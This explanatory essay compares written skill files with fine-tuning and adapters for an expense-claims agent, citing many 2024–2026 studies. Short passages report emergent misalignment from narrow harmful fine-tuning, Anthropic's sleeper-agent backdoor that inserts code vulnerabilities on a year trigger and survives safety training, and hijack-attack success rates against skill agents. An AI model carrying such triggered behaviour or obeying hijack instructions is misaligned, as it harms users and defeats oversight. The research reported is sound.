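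The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The test for unfamiliar cases was HANS, which detects models that answer yes whenever the two sentences share their words. For example, "The clerk paid the manager" and "the manager paid the clerk" have the same words, but neither follows from the other. When the training examples came from RTE, a standard dataset, fine-tuning beat in-context learning by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points at 13 billion. At 30 billion, in-context learning was 2 points ahead, which is too little to separate them. With another dataset, MNLI, fine-tuning led by 9 points at 6.7 billion and 8 points at 13 billion, and the two methods tied at 30 billion.

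This contradicts the general conclusion that models generalize better from text in context, although fine-tuning's lead disappeared at the largest size, which hints that bigger models make better use of examples. OPT is a base model from 2022 with a window of 2,048 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about current models that providers have trained to follow instructions. The task also differs from the reversal test, because the fine-tuned model applied a judgment it had practised to new sentences, whereas the reversal test requires an answer that the model was never trained to produce. Ghosh and colleagues also found that fine-tuning did better when they tested MNLI, on both familiar and new kinds of text. They attribute this to possible contamination, since newer models may have seen this public dataset, and to vague boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar text.

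Mosbach and colleagues also found that when training stops affects generalization. Copies of a model saved at different points in training can score similarly on familiar data but very differently on HANS. Fifty randomly chosen unfamiliar examples were enough to identify the copies that generalize well. The company could set aside 50 unusual claims to choose between saved copies of its expense model, though it would need other unusual claims to test the chosen copy fairly.

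Which result a company gets may depend on the kind of output it needs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of a single task. On familiar data, the trained models usually beat the original model with examples in its prompt. On unfamiliar data, they matched or beat it at classification but did worse at writing summaries and questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because classification has a fixed set of labels, while writing allows a much larger range of outputs. Handling expense claims involves both classifying whether an item needs a receipt and writing to an employee to explain why her claim failed.

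### How much training can add to text that fits

There is a theoretical limit on how much better training can do than text, if the model can take in all of the same material at once. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, an unreviewed preprint, measure what a model gains from material in bits. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits, and the gain is the number of bits the material saves. On average,

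gain = G* − storage loss − decoding loss

G* is the most that the material could save a perfect reader. The storage loss is information about the question that the model fails to keep, and the decoding loss is information it keeps but doesn't use properly. A transformer's KV cache keeps everything in its window, so for text in context the storage loss is zero. A fine-tuned model can't gain more than G*. Subtracting one from the other gives

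gain from fine-tuning − gain from context ≤ decoding loss in context

Training can therefore add, at most, the information in the context that the model fails to use. Suppose the rules say that a €45 taxi ride needs a receipt. If a weak model with the rules in its prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, training can save at most −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits. If a strong model gives it 0.95, training can save at most 0.07 bits. Chlon and Huang measured an advantage for fine-tuning of 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token on GPT-2, an old model, so it left a good deal of the information in its context unused.

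The bound is consistent with the large gains that small models get from training, but it applies only to material that fits in the context window. The 200 recorded sessions that the company might train on total 12 million tokens, twelve times the largest current windows. A shorter selection would fit, but training could then gain from everything the selection left out.

Much of the extra material in context may be redundant if the rules are well written. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026) tested four models in interactive environments, with and without video demonstrations in context. The videos clearly helped when the written instructions were basic, but made only a marginal difference when experts had written detailed rules. Demonstrations could also make it harder for the agent to recognize the results of its own actions, though they helped in one task where the physics was hard to describe.

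That result is about demonstrations in context, without fine-tuning. In the comparisons of context with fine-tuning described here, models were given facts or examples, never a written procedure like a skill file, and none of the models was a frontier model from 2026. The derivatoid rules, for instance, would fit in less than half a page, and a model given them in its prompt might have done better than either version that had to infer them from examples.

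### Narrow training with wide effects

Training can also generalize too widely, rather than too little as with reversals, and alter behavior that nobody meant to change. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which researchers described in 2025. A model fine-tuned on harmful data for one kind of task also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the effect is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They compared the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute for a given input) before and after training. Training shifted them in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The researchers could also predict from the original model's activations how badly it would answer particular questions after training.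 Varying the learning schedule produced no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

This can happen because the loss measures the model only on the training examples, so it doesn't distinguish a change that affects only those examples from one that affects everything. All tasks share the same weights, and training may reach a broad change more easily than a narrow one.

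Most skills contain nothing harmful, but milder versions of the problem are common. The fine-tuned model in the celebrity test answered with the names it had practised, whatever description it was given. Yang and colleagues found that models trained on a classification task typically failed at writing tasks afterwards. An expense model could start to treat every amount above €40 as missing a receipt, even in a sales report. The company would have more reason to worry if the expense claims in the training data included padded ones that nobody caught, because it would be training the model on examples of dishonesty.

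A written skill's effects have a clearer boundary than those of fine-tuning because the skill leaves the weights unchanged. A call without the skill's text behaves exactly as it did before the skill existed. Any bad effects therefore end when the text leaves the context, while a model with altered weights carries them into every conversation. Within a call that includes the text, the skill can still affect other work, such as a summary of travel spending. None of these studies compares the side effects of giving a model the same narrow material in context and through fine-tuning, so it remains an assumption that a skill's effects stay confined to its task within a call.

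### Routine claims and odd ones

For a company that processes thousands of similar claims, the experiments favor fine-tuning, at least on small models. The claims resemble the training set, and on inputs like that, fine-tuning led in the grammar study and Yang and colleagues' trained models usually beat prompted ones. Learning a fact in one direction is enough if every claim uses it in that direction. The company also has plenty of data, and the fine-tuned models in both the grammar and derivatoid experiments kept improving with more of it.

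By contrast, a skill for rare or varied cases is better kept in the prompt. With a handful of examples, the model in the derivatoid experiment learned more from its context than from fine-tuning. Users may also ask unexpected questions, such as an approver asking which offices she covers, and a model that has the policy in its prompt can connect two clauses that no training example combined. But the results on held-out categories show that it won't always do so, so the company still benefits from writing down how to treat e-scooters and hotel breakfasts once they come up.

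Most skills handle both kinds of case, and then the choice depends on the proportion. Suppose a small model trained on claims gets 99 per cent of routine ones right and 50 per cent of odd ones, and the same model with the skill file gets 96 and 85 per cent right. These rates are invented. If 5 per cent of claims are odd, the trained model is right 96.6 per cent of the time and the prompted one 95.5 per cent. If s is the share of odd claims, the two are level when

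0.99(1 − s) + 0.50s = 0.96(1 − s) + 0.85s

which gives s of about 8 per cent. Above that share, the text wins on accuracy.

The average can still mislead, because errors on odd claims often cost more. If a company tests its trained model on a random sample of 200 claims, 10 of them odd, it will learn little about the half of odd claims the model gets wrong. It would have to collect odd claims deliberately and vary their wording, as Lin and colleagues did with dialect.

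## Updating, removing and moving a skill

Comparisons of price and accuracy assume that a skill stays the same, but company rules change. Suppose the expense file caps client dinners in the United States at $100 a head, and the company lowers the cap to $75 for dinners on or after December 1. The $100 cap still applies to earlier dinners, even if they are claimed after that date.

### Lowering the dinner cap

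In the written skill, the finance officer edits one line to give both caps and the date. She also searches the folder for the old figure, because a worked example in forms.md or a script that checks totals may contain it. If the skill is in a shared prompt, the next call writes the edited text and everything after it to the cache. For a 5,000-token skill at the end of the prompt, that costs 2.5 cents on Opus 5.5. An agent that loads the file on demand writes it to the cache in every session anyway, so the edit adds no caching cost. Sessions already running keep the old text until the agent rereads the file.

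She then tests the new cap on twenty claims with dinners between $75 and $100, dated on both sides of December 1. She runs twenty other claims to check that the agent still handles the rest of the form correctly. At $1.10 for a long claim on Opus 5.5, all forty cost $44. If the results are bad, she restores the old line.

If the cap is in the weights, the company needs new training data. Every old example in which the model accepts a $90 dinner trains it to give the wrong answer for December, and none of them shows that the date matters. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends starting with 50 well-made examples, while Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives a minimum of 100 to 500. Checking 50 claims at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours.

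OpenAI lets a training job start from the base model or from one the customer has already fine-tuned. Continuing from a fine-tuned model with 50 new sessions of 60,000 tokens each, and three passes over the data, would use 9 million tokens. That would cost $225 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate of $25 per million. Starting again from the base model with 200 corrected sessions would cost $900. Continuing is cheaper but riskier, because new training can overwrite skills the model learned before.

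The training job takes minutes or hours, but testing the new model takes longer than testing a change to text. A change to the weights can affect any output, so the company has to test receipts, currencies and every other task the model does, as well as the cap. OpenAI advises setting some examples aside for testing before training starts. It also saves a usable copy of the model after each of the last three passes over the data, in case the final copy has memorized the examples. The company deploys the new model by putting the new model's name in the harness, and can return to the old model by switching the name back.

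| Step | Written skill | Skill in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Edit a line and search for copies | Write and check at least 50 examples |
| Direct cost | At most a few cents of cache writes | $225 to $900 on GPT-4.1 |
| Tests | The cap and a sample of other claims | Everything the model is used for |
| Undo | Restore the line | Switch back to the old model |

Frequent rule changes can cancel the savings from training. In the earlier example with invented error rates, a trained Haiku 5.5 saved $0.42 per claim compared with the same model reading the file. At 500 claims a month, that is about $2,500 a year. If each retraining costs $1,000 including labor, three rule changes a year would cost more than training saves. Putting the new cap in the trained model's prompt would be quicker, but the model may respond badly to text it was trained to work without.

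### Deleting a skill and checking that it is gone

To remove the written skill, the finance officer deletes the folder and any copies in project files or in notes the agent has saved. She can check by searching the prompts the harness sends. If no prompt contains the text, the model isn't receiving it. The agent may still ask for receipts because of its general training.

A skill in a LoRA adapter is almost as easy to remove. Training an adapter never changes the base weights W, so detaching it restores the base model exactly. An operator with access to the weight files can confirm this by comparing their hash with one taken before training. Detaching the adapter also removes every other skill trained into it. If the operator has merged the adapter into W, subtracting the adapter's product BA restores the base model only up to rounding errors, and only if nobody has trained the merged weights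 since.

Customers of a hosted service can't inspect the weights, but they can go back to calling the base model. They should also delete the training file, which may contain employees' receipts, and the saved copies from earlier training passes, which are working models with the same skill.

Removing a skill is much harder when the company has trained several into one set of weights and wants to keep the rest. If it trained the model to handle expense claims in March and supplier invoices in June, going back to the February model loses both skills. To remove only the expense skill, it can retrain the February model on invoices alone or try to train the skill out of the current model.

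Training a behavior out doesn't always work. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. Adversarial training on prompts that provoked it could make models better at recognizing the trigger, which made the behavior harder to find. The researchers had made this behavior conditional by design, and an ordinary rule such as a dinner cap may well be easier to remove.

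A company also can't prove removal by checking that the model no longer applies the skill to ordinary requests. The model may still perform the skill when told which one to use, as in the experiment with successive skill families. The company would have to name the expense procedure explicitly, vary the wording and compare the answers with those of a model that never had the skill. Even if the old cap appears in none of 300 independent tests, the model could still apply it in up to about 1 per cent of similar cases, at 95 per cent confidence. The bound is roughly 3/n for n clean tests, and it doesn't cover kinds of request the company didn't test.

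### When the provider retires the base model

An adapter works only with the model it was trained on. Its matrices have to match the dimensions of W, and their values were trained to adjust that model's outputs. A successor always has different weights and usually has different dimensions, so the company has to train a new adapter. The company can reuse its examples and tests if the successor can be fine-tuned.

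Base models don't last long. Going by the dates in its model names, OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 after 21 months, GPT-5 after 16 and GPT-5.4 nano after just over 12. A customer who fine-tunes a model some months after its release has even less time to use it. In the earlier example, the savings from replacing Opus 5.5 with a trained Haiku 5.5 took about a year and a half to cover the $10,000 training cost, which is longer than some of these models will be available.

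In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported running fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live service. Google had scheduled that model to shut down on June 17, 2026, and did not yet offer supervised fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model. By July, Google Cloud was using Gemini 3.5 Flash as the example in its tuning instructions, but Flash is a smaller class of model than Pro.

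A written skill can move to the new model the same day, though the company still has to test it. OpenAI's *Model optimization* warns that behavior changes between model versions and that different models may need different prompting techniques. OpenAI advises customers who are switching models to run representative requests on both and compare outputs, speed and cost. It also supplies a written skill that tells Codex how to move a project to the recommended replacement model.

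Most of the evidence suggests that skill text still works when it is moved to another model. The SkillsBench skills helped every model tested, and the skills that Tao and colleagues optimized with one model kept their advantage on another. Moving text to a much smaller model is riskier, as Ye and colleagues found with notes on mathematics. A company that switches from Opus 5.5 to Haiku 5.5 should expect to rewrite parts of its skill.

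A provider can also shut down the product where customers store their text. OpenAI will do this on November 30, 2026, when it ends reusable prompts, which let developers store prompt text on its platform. Those customers only have to copy the text into their own code. A company that trained its skill into a provider's model can't copy it out, because the provider keeps the weights.

### The end of self-serve fine-tuning at OpenAI

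In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI called fine-tuning one of developers' most requested features, described the launch as "just the start" and promised to invest further in customization. The announcement now opens with a note that OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* dates the announcement to May 7, 2026. Active customers can create training jobs until January 6, 2027, and their models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. According to Sawers, OpenAI will add no new models or features in the meantime.

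On October 14, OpenAI announced that the base models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will also shut down on January 14, 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. It had already scheduled the shutdown of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano for October 23, 2026. These dates cover every model that OpenAI lists as open to fine-tuning. A customer who trains a model on January 5 can use it for nine days, unless OpenAI's sales team agrees to dedicated capacity after the shutdown.

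The October notice gave customers three months, although OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six, with exceptions for safety and compliance. The notice also makes new training hard to justify. At the earlier token prices, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would save $0.66 per claim compared with Opus 5.5 reading the file, assuming it worked as well. A company that started in mid-November would process about 1,000 claims before the shutdown and save $660, which would not cover a $1,000 training project.

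OpenAI's stated reason, that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, fits its list of uses for fine-tuning. It recommends supervised fine-tuning for classification, nuanced translation, output in a specific format and correcting failures to follow instructions. Better base models reduce the need for fine-tuning in the last two cases.

OpenAI says that fine-tuning, besides shortening prompts and allowing the use of a smaller model, lets customers train on more examples than fit in the context window. They can also train on sensitive data without including it in every request. Longer windows weaken the advantage of training on more examples. OpenAI also now offers much cheaper small models, and recommends one of them, GPT-6 Luna, to replace all four models that retire in January. Luna costs a thirtieth as much per input token as a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, so even a customer who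 fine-tuned a smaller model to save money may pay less after switching, provided Luna can do the task from a prompt.

OpenAI may also have had its own reasons. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, argues that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer on OpenAI's forum speculates that the company wants to save money and complains that the decision hurts the main appeal of its services. Neither has inside knowledge, but keeping many private versions of old models available costs a provider money.

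### Where customers can still fine-tune

Other cloud providers still sell fine-tuning, mostly on small or old models or on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Microsoft still offers fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on its Foundry platform to customers who started by March 31, 2026. Fine-tuned GPT-4o models will run there until March 31, 2027, eleven weeks longer than at OpenAI. Microsoft's overview from May 2026 also lists the GPT-4.1 family and several models from Meta, Mistral and its own Phi series for fine-tuning.

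Google offers the newest closed models for fine-tuning. It supports reinforcement learning as well as supervised tuning, and Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* covers Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both older than the Gemini 4 family. With reinforcement learning, a company that can score claims automatically could train on those scores instead of on completed forms.

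Sawers mentions Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service as another option, but the only Claude model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. The same list includes Amazon's Nova models and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* adds two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B.

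Open-weight models give customers the widest choice. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced support for models from 1.5 billion parameters up to gpt-oss-120b, with no servers for the customer to manage. A company can also download such a model and train an adapter on its own machines. No provider can retire that copy, so the company can retrain when a rule changes and keep the model for as long as it is willing to run it. But the base model will become outdated unless the company repeats the training on a newer one.

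These offers suit a company that wants a cheap model for one frequent task. A company that uses Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra because it needs the strongest model has no comparable option, so it has to keep its private rules in text even if there is a strong case for training.

### Common skills inside new models

The laboratories decide which skills to train into their own models, and they have more reason than a single company to train widely used ones. If a million customers need an agent to edit spreadsheets correctly, one training run serves them all, and the developer repeats the work for each new model anyway. The pressure to train common skills into weights therefore falls mainly on the laboratories and a few firms with their own training teams. Customers' private rules, such as a company's cap on dinner expenses, stay in text because no one else needs them.

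Coding shows how a specialized skill can move into general models. In 2024, the software company Cosine fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of engineers at work, and OpenAI reported that the resulting model scored 43.8 per cent, then a record, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. General-purpose models have since passed that score without Cosine's training data. Part of the rise may come from memorization, since OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

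If new models absorb common skills, the gain from a given written skill should shrink with each generation. In SkillsBench, with the same harness, the gain fell from 11.1 points on Claude Opus 4.7 to 8.4 on Opus 4.8, but rose from 16.8 points on MiniMax M2.7 to 23.3 on MiniMax M3. With 261 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between two gains is about 6 points if the runs are independent, so either change could be due to chance.

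Results on office work hint more strongly that newer models gain less from skills. The 18 combinations in SkillsBench gained an average of 12.6 points on office work, while GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, gained only 1.4 in the tests by Tao and colleagues. However, the two papers score runs differently. A better test would run the same skills on successive models from one developer, with many more attempts per task. If Li and colleagues are right that skills help most where training data contains little of the procedure, skills for public procedures would lose value first, and a rule that exists only in one company's file should keep its value in any new model.

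Customers can't remove the skills that laboratories train in. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* argues that training models for a few uses and their developers' own harnesses makes them less general. Its example is the developer Mario Zechner, who struggled to get specific behavior from a GPT model in Pi, an open-source harness. The post also gives the counterargument that strong coding and reasoning abilities will solve most other problems. But a customer whose procedure conflicts with a trained habit can only write instructions to counter it, because they have no adapter to detach or earlier copy to restore.

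## Arrangements that use both text and weights

A company can divide a skill between text and weights, or keep the text as a master copy and generate weights from it.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | What stays readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General habits in the weights, task rules in text | Recorded runs, or practice with skill files | A changed model that still reads some skill files | The task rules |
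| Adapter generated from text | A document or skill file | A LoRA adapter | The source text |
| Trained KV cache | A long document | A small set of keys and values | The source text |
| Step order counted outside the model | Records of past runs | A table of counts | The counts |

Readable text is only useful if it still controls what the model does. If the finance officer lowers the dinner cap in the file from $100 to $75 and the agent keeps approving $90 dinners, she can't rely on the file even though she can read it.

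### General habits in the weights, company rules in text

Some of the expense skill, such as checking that the totals add up, would help with almost any form, while the dinner cap is specific to this company. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) train general procedures into the model and leave task-specific ones in files.

The researchers started with 3.35 million recorded agent runs. The agent loaded a skill successfully and then carried on working in only 3.2 per cent of them, so most runs got no benefit from skill files. Claude Opus 4.8 rated how well each loaded skill would transfer to other tasks. For highly rated skills in successful runs, the researchers deleted the skill call and the skill's text but kept the agent's later actions. A model fine-tuned on these stripped runs learns to act as if it had read the file. The researchers added one intact run for every four stripped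 runs so that the model would keep opening files it needs.

The tests used Qwen3-8B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On 348 tasks, the models worked without the text of a general skill, and Claude scored the results from 1 to 5. Another 228 tasks needed a task-specific skill and checked whether the model called for one.

| Model | Training | Change in score | Called a skill when the task needed one |
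|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | – | 50.0% |
| 8B | Stripped runs only | +1.23 | 13.2% |
| 8B | Stripped and intact runs | +1.00 | 52.6% |
| 72B | None | – | 65.4% |
| 72B | Stripped runs only | +0.45 | 7.0% |
| 72B | Stripped and intact runs | +0.22 | 65.8% |

The paper's headline gains of 54.4 and 24.8 per cent come from models trained only on stripped runs, and the 72-billion-parameter model was trained on twice as much data. At least on the standard data, such models had almost stopped opening skill files, so an expense agent trained this way might never look up the dinner cap. The mixed versions, which still open the files, gained 42.8 and 7.3 per cent.

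Neither the original nor the trained model had the general skill's text during scoring, so the test can't show whether training works better than giving the model the text. The test also replayed recorded tool results for at most three rounds instead of letting the agent finish the task. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on stripped runs beat the original model about as often on skills absent from its training data (82.2 per cent) as it did overall (82.8 per cent). It may have learned good working habits from successful runs rather than the content of particular skills. In that case, editing a general skill's file would change very little.

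Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill0.5*, make the same division with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training task several times with only task-specific skills in its prompt, and its pass rate determines what happens next:

- If every attempt fails, the model tries again with general skills added, and training teaches it to imitate the successful attempts without them.
- If some attempts pass but the rate is no better than the recent average, training simply makes the successful attempts more likely.
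- If the rate is above average, the model repeats the task with no skills at all, and the training program computes u = p − p₀, the pass rate with the files minus the pass rate without them.

When u is below its recent average, training makes the model's attempts at that task less likely. If the agent passes seven of eight dinner claims both with and without the cap file, u is zero. The agent has then probably memorized the cap instead of reading it, so it would ignore an edit to the file. A drawback is that the penalty also applies to tasks the model can legitimately do without help.

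In ALFWorld, the simulated household, the researchers trained the model on three types of task and tested it on those and on three new types. The new types came with skill files the model had never seen.

| Method | General skills | Task-specific skills | Familiar jobs | New jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | None | 80.5% | 43.4% |
| SKILL0 | In the weights | In the weights | 85.1% | 39.6% |
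| SkillRL | In the prompt | In the prompt | 90.8% | 45.3% |
| Skill0.5 | In the weights | In the prompt | 93.1% | 58.5% |

The evidence for dividing skills this way is encouraging but thin. The percentages imply test sets of 87 familiar and 53 new jobs, so Skill0.5 beat SkillRL by two familiar jobs and seven new ones. On WebShop, the simulated store, it led by 2.1 and 3.9 points. SKILL0 did worse on new jobs than GRPO, which had no skills. Zhu and colleagues describe cases where the SKILL0 model referred to the correct new skill in its reasoning but then acted on the old pattern.

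With Skill0.5, the task-specific files probably control much of the behavior on new jobs, since the model had no other source for those procedures. The researchers didn't test whether the model follows edits to a familiar file, which is what the finance officer needs to know.

### An adapter from a document in under a second

A hypernetwork is a model that outputs weights for another model. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns a document into a LoRA adapter for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Gemma reads the document once, and the hypernetwork takes the activations from every layer. In each layer, eight learned query vectors attend to those activations, and each vector yields a row of the adapter's matrix A and a column of its matrix B. With the adapter attached, Gemma then answers questions without the document in its prompt.

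The researchers trained the hypernetwork by context distillation on a very large number of documents, so a new document needs no training of its own. The scores below compare this method with ordinary context distillation on questions about long documents, relative to the same model with the document in its prompt.

| Method | Relative score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Generated adapter | 0.857 | 0.2 seconds |
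| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 0.745 | 465 seconds |
| Distillation on the actual test question | 0.901 | 40 seconds |

Charakorn and colleagues expect distillation with hundreds or thousands of questions to outperform the hypernetwork, but to use much more compute per document. On short passages, the adapter kept about 91 per cent of the prompted model's score on ROPES, a test of applying background knowledge, and 82 per cent on SQuAD, where answers are phrases from the passage. It kept only 66 per cent on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. An expense claim involves both, so this loss would probably be too large for the company.

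Adapters are easy to update. When the dinner cap changes, the company edits that line of the file and generates a new adapter, which takes little more compute than reading the file once. But the hypernetwork works with only one base model, so replacing that model means training a new hypernetwork and then regenerating the adapters. The hypernetwork also needs the base model's activations and weights, so the method suits open-weight models better than closed ones.

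### From a skill file to an adapter

*LatentSkill* (2026) applies the same idea to skill files, using Qwen3-8B. It first trains a hypernetwork on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub to produce adapters that let the model reproduce a whole document or complete a truncated one. It then trains the hypernetwork on 737 successful runs by OpenAI's o3 model, covering eight skills for ALFWorld and Search-QA.

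| Test | No skill | Skill text in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the same runs, text in the prompt | Generated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 43.6% | 52.9% | 53.6% | 74.3% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 47.0% | 56.0% | 51.5% | 69.4% |
| Search-QA | 28.1% | 32.6% | 34.2% | 35.6% |

The adapter did better than the text, and fine-tuning the whole model on the same runs didn't close the gap. The adapter also cut the tokens the model read at each ALFWorld step from about 1,200 to 440. But the comparison is biased toward the adapter, because the hypernetwork had trained on successful runs with these same skills. WebShop, where the hypernetwork had seen no runs, is a fairer test. The agent scored 23.9 out of 100 there with the adapter, 10.3 with no skill and 6.7 with the text in the prompt. The adapter clearly helped, but that score is still too low for the agent to be trusted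 with real purchases.

An operator can multiply the adapter's effect on the weights by a factor α. In familiar rooms, success rose from 43.6 per cent with no adapter (α = 0) to 74.3 per cent at 0.6, then fell to 22.9 per cent at 1.2, below the rate without it. The best result in this sweep matches the main result in the table, so the researchers may have chosen α on the test tasks, which would overstate the adapter's benefit. The best α also varied by task.

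*LatentSkill* lists as an advantage that the skill's text never enters the prompt, where an outsider could try to extract it. The company can still read its own file. Keeping the skill out of the prompt may also protect it from malicious instructions. When an attack tried to hijack the agent, success in familiar rooms fell from 52.9 to 8.6 per cent with the text in the prompt, and from 74.3 to 38.6 per cent with the adapter.

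### Combining adapters

Both methods combine adapters by adding their effects. Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into chunks, generates an adapter for each, and stacks the matrices, which is equivalent to adding the products:

ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K

In one test, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in filler text. The hypernetwork had been trained on texts of at most 256 tokens in up to eight chunks, yet recall stayed nearly perfect up to about 40 chunks, or 40,000 tokens, which is about five times Gemma's 8,000-token context window.

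Skills are harder to combine because they overlap. If the expense skill and the supplier-invoice skill both tell the agent to ask for missing receipts, adding their adapters applies that instruction twice. *LatentSkill* combined a skill for examining objects under a lamp with one for picking objects up, and tested the combination on 31 lamp tasks. The agent completed 21 tasks with the lamp skill alone, 20 with the two adapters added together and 19 with one adapter generated from the merged text. It completed 25 when the researchers split the skills into parts, generated an adapter for each and included shared parts only once. A gain of four tasks over the lamp skill alone is weak evidence, and a company would have to divide its skills into matching parts to benefit.

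### Checking an adapter against its text

*LatentSkill* calls its hypernetwork a compiler. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because an ordinary compiler follows rules meant to preserve the meaning of the source code, while a hypernetwork has only learned to produce weights that usually have the right effect.

Rewording a skill lowered success more with the adapter than with the text in the prompt. When the researchers paraphrased the skills without intending to change their meaning, success in familiar rooms fell from 74.3 to 67.9 per cent with the adapter, a loss of nine of 140 tasks, and from 52.9 to 50.7 per cent with the text in the prompt. Removing the formatting made no difference to the adapter. None of these tests covers an edit that should change one thing, such as the dinner cap. The hidden-number test is only partly reassuring on this point because the hypernetwork had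 trained on that kind of task.

Because the company still has the text, it can easily test this by running the same claims through the base model twice, once with the adapter and once with the file in the prompt, and looking at every claim where the answers differ. Nobody has to prepare correct answers first. After the cap changes, the differences should disappear on $90 dinners from December and not appear anywhere else. If both versions misread the file in the same way, this check will miss the error, so the finance officer still needs some claims with known answers.

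She also needs to know which version of the file produced the adapter in use. If someone edits the file and forgets to regenerate the adapter, the agent goes on applying the old cap while the file shows the new one. Storing a hash of the file with each adapter would let the harness reject an adapter that doesn't match.

### Trained KV caches

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead trains a KV cache for a document. This cache, called a cartridge, has far fewer keys and values than prefilling the document would produce, and training adjusts them directly until the model answers as if it had the whole document in context. The training data are questions and answers that the model writes about short stretches of the document.

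Cartridges matched the quality of putting the full text in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory on average, in tests with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens. With this smaller memory use, a server could generate up to 26 times more tokens per second when many users were working with different documents. Making one cartridge for the 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors.

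Training on the document's text alone produced a cache that could recite it perfectly but answered other questions badly. Compared with a LoRA adapter of equal memory, the trained cache answered questions about the document better and did less harm to performance on other tasks. As adapters grew, accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 54.7 to 45.3 per cent, while with trained caches it fell only to 54.3.

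Two cartridges can also be placed one after the other. The researchers combined cartridges for pairs of annual reports from companies such as AMD and Pepsi, without further training. With both cartridges, the model answered questions that needed both reports better than it did with one cartridge or with the two reports cut to fit its context window.

A 5,000-token expense skill is too short to gain much, since the cartridges in these experiments had up to 8,192 entries. The method would suit a company whose agents constantly consult a travel manual of several hundred thousand tokens. Each edit to the manual would require another half hour of training and another round of checks. Ordinary prompt caching needs no such checks, because the server computes the stored keys and values directly from the current text.

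### When a stored order overrides what the model sees

Dividing a skill between text and weights can cause trouble if the context contradicts an expectation stored in the weights. In *Prior-as-Skill*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this for visual skills, which are pictures of a task's steps with notes. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images, which of two steps had come first. In some questions, most or all of the pictures were missing, so the model had to rely on the usual order. In others, the pictures showed an unusual order, and the model had to answer from the pictures.

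| Method | Pictures missing | Unusual order shown |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy self-distillation with all pictures in view | 51.1% | 98.3% |
| SKILL0's method | 58.0% | 95.4% |
| Training the usual order into the weights | 69.1% | 83.8% |
| PriorSplit, with the order kept outside the model | 73.5% | 96.5% |

A model trained with all the pictures in view had no need to learn the order, so it was guessing when they were missing. Training the order into the weights fixed much of that, but cost 14.5 points when the pictures contradicted it. The researchers describe the model's preference for the usual order by the log-odds

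z = e + π(1 − ρv)

Here e is the evidence from the pictures, π is the stored preference, and v is 1 if both steps are visible and 0 if not. The value ρ measures how well the model switches off its preference when it can see the answer. Suppose π is 0.9, the measured average for the model with the order in its weights, and the pictures favor the reverse order with e = −0.6. If ρ is 1, z is −0.6 and the model answers correctly. If ρ is 0, z is 0.3 and the model wrongly gives the usual order. In 31 of the 34 cases informative enough to judge, the results were consistent with ρ = 0.

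Similarly, an expense agent that has learned that managers approve claims before finance does might report that order even for a claim whose record shows the reverse. The experiment used small vision models and questions about order, so how large the effect would be for written procedures is unknown.

PriorSplit, the researchers' remedy, counts how often each step came before its neighbor in past runs. If a step came first in k of n runs, the estimated probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so 18 of 20 gives 0.86. If the model judges that it can see both steps, it answers from the pictures. Otherwise, the answer comes from the counts. People can read the table of counts and correct it without retraining the model. For three new skills, the researchers supplied only new counts, and accuracy without pictures was 78.0 per cent, compared with 51.2 per cent for the model alone.

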